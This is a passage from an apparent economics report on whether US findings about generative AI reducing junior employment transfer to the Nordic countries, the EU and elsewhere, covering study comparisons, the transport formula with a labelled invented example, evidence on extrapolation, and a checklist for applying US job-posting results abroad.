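The most important limit is that the EU figure is an average over countries. If half of the EU's junior staff worked in countries with a fall of 8% and half in countries with no fall, the average would still be about −4%. The figure is therefore compatible with no fall in Finland and a much larger one elsewhere. It describes large employers across the EU reasonably well, but is a poor guide to any particular member state. It does not cover Norway or Britain, which are outside the EU.

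### Differences that data or design could produce

| Country | Study | Data end | What it compares | Result for young or junior workers in exposed jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, November 2025 | September 2025 | Most and least exposed fifths in the same firm, full-time, ages 22–25 | −15 log points |
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths and the other three, ages 22–25 | −19% |
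| Finland | Kauhanen and Rouvinen | September 2025 | American design | No fall |
| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | June 2025 | Most exposed quarter and the rest in the same employer, ages 22–25 | −5.5% at the end, −1.0% on average |
| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | Most and least exposed fifths in the same firm, ages 21–30 | About zero |
| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | American design | About −35 log points at the end, −3 on average; too imprecise to tell from zero |
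| Norway | Facius and Iacono | March 2025 | Three designs | Small falls, not significant |
| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | Decline in exposed occupations, but no larger where employers encourage AI |
| France | Bergeaud and colleagues | 2026 publication | More and less exposed occupations | Fewer permanent hires and fewer departures |
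| Germany | Storm and colleagues | 2025 publication | Experts and non-experts | Experts gain, others lose; no average displacement |
| Korea | Job counts by industry | 2026 | More and less exposed sectors | 285,000 fewer youth jobs, 94% in exposed sectors |
| United States and EU | Bagnoli and colleagues | Not comparable | Most exposed fifth, junior staff at large firms | −5.28% and −4.04% |

The two American studies use different methods and estimate falls of about 5% and about 14%, a wider gap than the one between Bagnoli and colleagues' American and European figures. One covers young workers at ADP's customers, and the other covers junior staff at the firms in the résumé data. A difference of ten points between an American study and a European one could therefore arise from the data alone, so −15 in the United States and −5.5 in Sweden do not show that the effect in Sweden is a third as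 large.

Age brackets may matter nearly as much. Many Americans finish a first degree at about 22, so people aged 22 to 25 include a lot of graduates in their first office jobs. In Sweden the median age at graduation is 27 or 28, and Finns also start their careers late. A Nordic sample of 22- to 25-year-olds therefore contains more students with part-time jobs and fewer new analysts and programmers than an American one. If AI mainly reduces openings for new graduates, the Nordic studies would find a smaller effect even if employers behaved the same way as in the US. Looking at ages 26 to 30 partly corrects for this. At those ages the Finnish estimate is still zero, and the Swedish fall is nearly as large as for the youngest group.

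The end dates of the studies' data also differ by up to a year and a half. Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop at the end of 2024, before the Norwegian gap at large firms opened.

The contrast between Finland and Sweden could also be largely due to measurement. Sweden's occupation codes are out of date, and its economists used their own exposure index, which gave a different timing from the American scores when they analysed job advertisements. Running the American scores and the Poisson regression on Swedish records with up-to-date codes would settle the question.

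The gap between Finland and the United States is harder to attribute to method, because the two studies use the same equation, exposure scores and final month. Their samples differ, however, and ADP's customers are not typical of the American economy, so part of the gap may come from which Americans the payroll data cover. Any remaining gap would be a real difference between the two countries. Its size is unknown because no one has run the American design on a register covering every American employee.

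## When a US estimate can be carried to another country

A government without its own payroll study may still want to know what the US results mean for its young workers. An estimate has external validity if it also holds outside the place where researchers made it. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe that researchers usually list reasons why a result might not hold elsewhere but rarely state the assumptions under which it would, which the paper sets out to state.

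### The transport formula

In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works in each age group. New York has an older population, so the Los Angeles average may be wrong there. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can average the Los Angeles results again, using New York's age groups:

effect in the target = sum over groups of (effect in that group in the source × the group's share of the target's population)

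Age is the effect modifier here. For AI and jobs, the groups might be occupations, with the United States as the source.

The formula gives the right answer only under certain conditions. The groups must capture every difference between the two places that changes the effect, and researchers must have measured those differences in both. The treatment must not change which group people belong to. Every group in the target must also exist in the source. Finally, the source estimate must be a causal effect, which a randomised trial can provide but the American payroll comparison may not.

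The first condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills, which improve with age, but not age itself. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger, they will be younger than Angelenos with equal skills, so the treatment will affect the two groups differently. Job titles have the same weakness because people with the same title may do different tasks.

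AI use breaks the second condition, because people could start using generative AI only once it existed. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must then be the target country's shares after the treatment. Even this correction fails if something unmeasured affects both AI use and employment. For example, if firms that are already growing adopt AI sooner, American adopters and non-adopters differ in growth as well as in AI use.

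A technology can have the same effect per adopting firm in two countries even if one has far fewer adopters. But its effect on all young workers in exposed occupations also depends on the number of adopters.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The US effect is the fall in employment of young workers in exposed occupations, relative to young workers in less exposed ones.

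| Exposed occupations | US effect | Share of US group | Share of target group | Contribution, US | Contribution, target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software and IT | −25% | 40% | 15% | −10.0 | −3.75 |
| Customer service and office support | −15% | 30% | 35% | −4.5 | −5.25 |
| Other professional work | −5% | 30% | 50% | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | −16.0 | −11.5 |

The target country has fewer young programmers, so reweighting reduces the effect from 16% to 11.5%. If 50% of these workers use AI in the United States and 30% do in the target country, multiplying 11.5% by 30/50 to adjust for the difference gives 6.9%.

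| Step | Estimate for the target |
| --- | --- |
| Use the US figure unchanged | −16% |
| Reweight by occupation | −11.5% |
| Also scale by AI use (30% against 50%) | −6.9% |
| Scale by use, but only for half of the effect | −9.2% |
| Scale all of it, with a survey that puts use at 15% | −3.5% |

The last two rows show how sensitive the scaled estimate is to assumptions and data. Multiplying by the ratio of use assumes that the effect is proportional to use, which the transport formula does not imply. Some firms may have stopped hiring juniors because of what they expect AI to do. If such expectations caused half of the American effect and are equally common in the target country, only the other half should be scaled by the ratio of use. The choice of survey matters as much. European surveys put AI use at work at 15% or 30%, depending on who was surveyed and what counted as use, and choosing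 the lower figure halves the estimate.

Groups missing from the US data add further uncertainty. Suppose 30% of the young people in exposed jobs in the target country are apprentices, on contracts with no close American equivalent, and the other 70% have the mix in the table. That 70% contributes 0.7 × −11.5, or about −8 points. If the unknown effect on apprentices is between zero and −25%, the total is between about −8% and −16%, before adjusting for use.

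### What reweighting cannot fix

Workers with strict employment protection are also missing from US data, and this gap is harder to deal with. The 39-country study that King's College London summarised found larger falls in job postings where protection was stricter. Hardly any Americans work under rules as strict as those in much of Europe, so even a larger American sample would include almost nobody whose results could stand in for those of European workers.

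Employers may also respond differently to the same amount of AI use. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that most employers in exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives and that new AI-related tasks were widespread. Employers had reorganised the work, but earnings and hours had hardly changed. If American employers instead used the time saved to hire fewer juniors, adjusting for the amount of use would not make the two countries' results match. The American payroll study cannot show whether they did, because its data do not include AI use at each workplace.

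A third problem is that other things were happening to the two economies at the same time. In this invented example, AI has the same effect in both:

| Change in exposed jobs relative to others | United States | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caused by AI | −10 | −10 |
| Caused by interest rates and other shocks | −6 | −1 |
| Measured gap | −16 | −11 |

Applying the American figure to the target country overstates its gap by five points, while comparing the two measured gaps wrongly suggests that AI has done less harm there. If Iscenko and Curto Millet are right that interest rates explain most of the American fall, the American figure would mainly reflect the Federal Reserve's decisions. Hernæs and Kostøl have a similar worry about the Nordic studies, whose results may differ because the countries had "differently confounded environments" rather than because AI affected them differently.

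Finally, the effect may appear in a different outcome. Hernæs and Kostøl expected Norwegian firms to adjust employment more than pay. But at firms with at least 20 workers, monthly earnings of people aged 31 to 60 rose by 1.3% to 1.8% more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, depending on the age group. These gaps are small and may have begun before ChatGPT, but a US estimate of employment could not have predicted them. The transport formula works on one outcome at a time, so a correct forecast of employment can miss most of the effect in a country that adjusts through pay or hours.

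### A Nordic test of scaling by use

The Nordic countries allow a rough check on the adoption step. Norway has the highest rate of AI use at work in Europe, so scaling by use alone predicts a larger effect there than in Sweden. But for the period up to early 2025, Lodefalk and colleagues found a relative fall of 5.5% among the youngest Swedish workers in exposed occupations, while Facius and Iacono found no robust fall in Norway at any age.

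The US estimate also fails to carry over to Finland. Finns used AI at work about as much as Americans did in 2025, or slightly less, so scaling the American gap of 15 log points by use predicts a Finnish gap of about 12 to 15 log points. Kauhanen and Rouvinen used the American design and found no gap.

Neither result proves that use is irrelevant. Outdated occupation codes may explain part of the fall in Sweden. If the gap that opened among young workers at large Norwegian firms in spring 2025 is real, the effect was larger in Norway than in Sweden, but it came later than scaling by use would suggest. The Swedish data end too early to show whether Sweden's gap grew as well.

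Hernæs and Kostøl point out that results differ among Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland even though their institutions are similar, so institutions alone cannot explain differences between countries. They also cite Bick and colleagues, who found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries in either Europe or the United States.

How people use AI may be a better basis for adjusting a US estimate than how many use it. The American payroll study found job losses in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and there are signs of the same pattern in Norway. Among Norwegians aged 21 to 30, employment in the occupations where people do this most fell by about 1.3% relative to those where they do it least. In the occupations where people most often work with the chatbot step by step, employment rose by about 1.7%. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero,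 and both rely on conversations with one company's chatbot. Until there is better evidence, scaling a US estimate by AI use is more helpful for showing how uncertain it is in another country than for correcting it.

### How well extrapolation works where it can be checked

Economists have tested extrapolation much more thoroughly in research on how having more children affects mothers' work. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third. Since chance decides the children's sex, economists can estimate the effect by comparing these families with others. Joshua Angrist and William Evans made this comparison with American data in 1998.

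Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2015), in *From Local to Global*, repeated a US natural experiment on fertility more than 100 times, using censuses from around the world going back to 1960. They could then predict the result in one place from the others and compare it with the actual result. *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation* extends this method to 139 censuses and to the effect of an additional child on the mother's work.

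Dehejia and colleagues found that accounting for features of the country reduced prediction errors more than accounting for features of individuals did. If that also holds for AI, reweighting by occupation, the easiest adjustment, leaves out the more important differences. As results accumulated, errors shrank towards zero when the researchers picked the most suitable reference for each target, but not when they pooled the available results indiscriminately. Even with the most suitable reference, the remaining errors were large compared with the effects themselves.

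For a country like Iceland, this favours starting from Norwegian estimates rather than US ones. But the Nordic studies disagree with one another, which shows that even a similar neighbour, or at least its data, can be a poor guide. Nobody can yet check this for AI, because only a handful of countries have comparable payroll or register studies.

### Evidence from the first adopters

Even many good studies can mislead if they were run in unusual places. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested this with an American energy-saving scheme. The company Opower mails households a report that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, utilities had run 111 trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial chose at random which households received the reports, so its result was sound for its own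 customers.

Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101, which turned out to be 1.26% of electricity use. After he adjusted for differences between the households, two methods overestimated the saving by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, so the predictions were between a third and a half too high. Adjusting for electric heating raised a prediction that was already too high, because homes with electric heating had saved more in the early trials and were more common in the later ones.

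The early sites differed from later ones in ways that household data did not capture. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. For-profit utilities tended to join later, after seeing others' results, and their customers responded less.

The American firms that adopted generative AI first are also a selected group. The adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified were larger and more likely to be in technology than other firms. If they adopted AI early because it suited their work unusually well, they probably replaced more junior work than later adopters will. The United States is an early adopter too. With one source country, the transport formula is valid only if similar workers in both countries respond identically, which Allcott considers rarely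 plausible for any pair of sites. With many source countries, the differences in response only have to average out.

The bias in AI studies could also go the other way, because early adopters may have been growing firms, which would make AI look less harmful to jobs than it is. AI has also improved a lot since 2023, whereas Opower's reports stayed much the same from one utility to the next. A Portuguese firm that adopts AI now gets a far more capable tool than an American firm did in 2023, so it might cut junior hiring more even if AI suits its work less well.

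### Three ways to use American research

A researcher abroad can import the American estimate, import only the method, or build a model from local figures.

| Practice | Taken from the United States | Needed from the target country | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Import the estimate | The size of the effect | Nothing, or occupation shares and AI use | Brings American shocks and institutions with it |
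| Import the design | The method, and usually the exposure scores | Employment records | Small samples, and scores that may not fit local jobs |
| Estimate a local model | Perhaps what AI is able to do | Wages, job turnover, customers' response to prices, AI use | Depends on figures that few countries have measured |

Applying a US estimate to another country is quick, and sometimes it is the only option. The estimate makes most sense as one end of a range, alongside an estimate from a more similar country.

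The Finnish and Norwegian researchers imported the US design, as Bagnoli and colleagues did for the European Union. With this approach, the local result can differ from the American one, but the exposure scores are still carried over, and the choice of scores can change the result a great deal. Bagnoli and colleagues tried several scores on the same junior employees at the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. Between October 2022 and October 2025, junior employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 3.9 points more than in the least exposed fifth when they used the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. The gap was 10.5 points when they used a score based on the tone of news coverage about AI and each task.

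Two countries with identical labour markets could therefore appear to differ by more than six points if their researchers used different scores. Bagnoli and colleagues avoided this by using the news-based score for both regions, but that score relies on American task descriptions, so it may rank European jobs less accurately.

An imported estimate can be more accurate than a local one. Allcott found that randomised trials from other utilities predicted a utility's energy savings better than a non-randomised estimate from the utility itself. This advantage mostly doesn't apply to AI, because the US payroll and job-posting estimates are not randomised either. A Finnish study with the same design has the same weaknesses as the US one, but it measures effects in Finland.

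Storm and colleagues went further in Germany by measuring exposure locally as well, combining German vacancies with employment records from 2017 to 2023. A full local model would also include wages, turnover and customers' response to prices. It might use US data only for the hours AI saves on a task, since the same saving can raise employment where wages are high and lower it where they are low.

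Only one of the three practices, using a local model, lets researchers estimate what would happen if a country changed its dismissal rules or if more firms adopted AI. But the results can vary widely with the assumptions, as Huang's national estimates for the United States did.

Countries with good registers should usually start by applying the US research design to their own data. A local model is more useful for comparing scenarios than for producing a single forecast.

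### Checks before applying a US posting result abroad

- Find out whether the US figure compares groups or counts all vacancies. Most posting studies estimate only relative effects.
- See how much the US estimate changes with its controls. Where the estimates differ as much as those of Liu and colleagues, choosing one figure already means taking a side on what else was reducing demand.
- Compare the dates of interest-rate rises. If the two central banks acted at different times, postings could fall at different times for reasons unrelated to AI.
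- Check whether the local job sites cover a steady share of vacancies and how accurately software identifies occupations. Falling coverage looks like falling demand, and coding errors can hide a real gap between exposed and other jobs.
- Compare the tasks behind the job titles. American scores may overstate exposure where people in the same occupation use computers less. The online data that accompany the *Global Automation Atlas* include exposure measures by country, occupation, industry and task.
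- Look for workers with no close American counterpart, such as apprentices or civil servants hired through competitions. American postings contain no effect that could apply to them.
- Use local job turnover to convert postings into jobs. Where people rarely change employer, a small cut in staff can cause a large percentage fall in hiring.
- Compare the result with a register study from the most similar country available. Registers count people whom firms employed, and a similar country is likely to share more of the features that change the effect.
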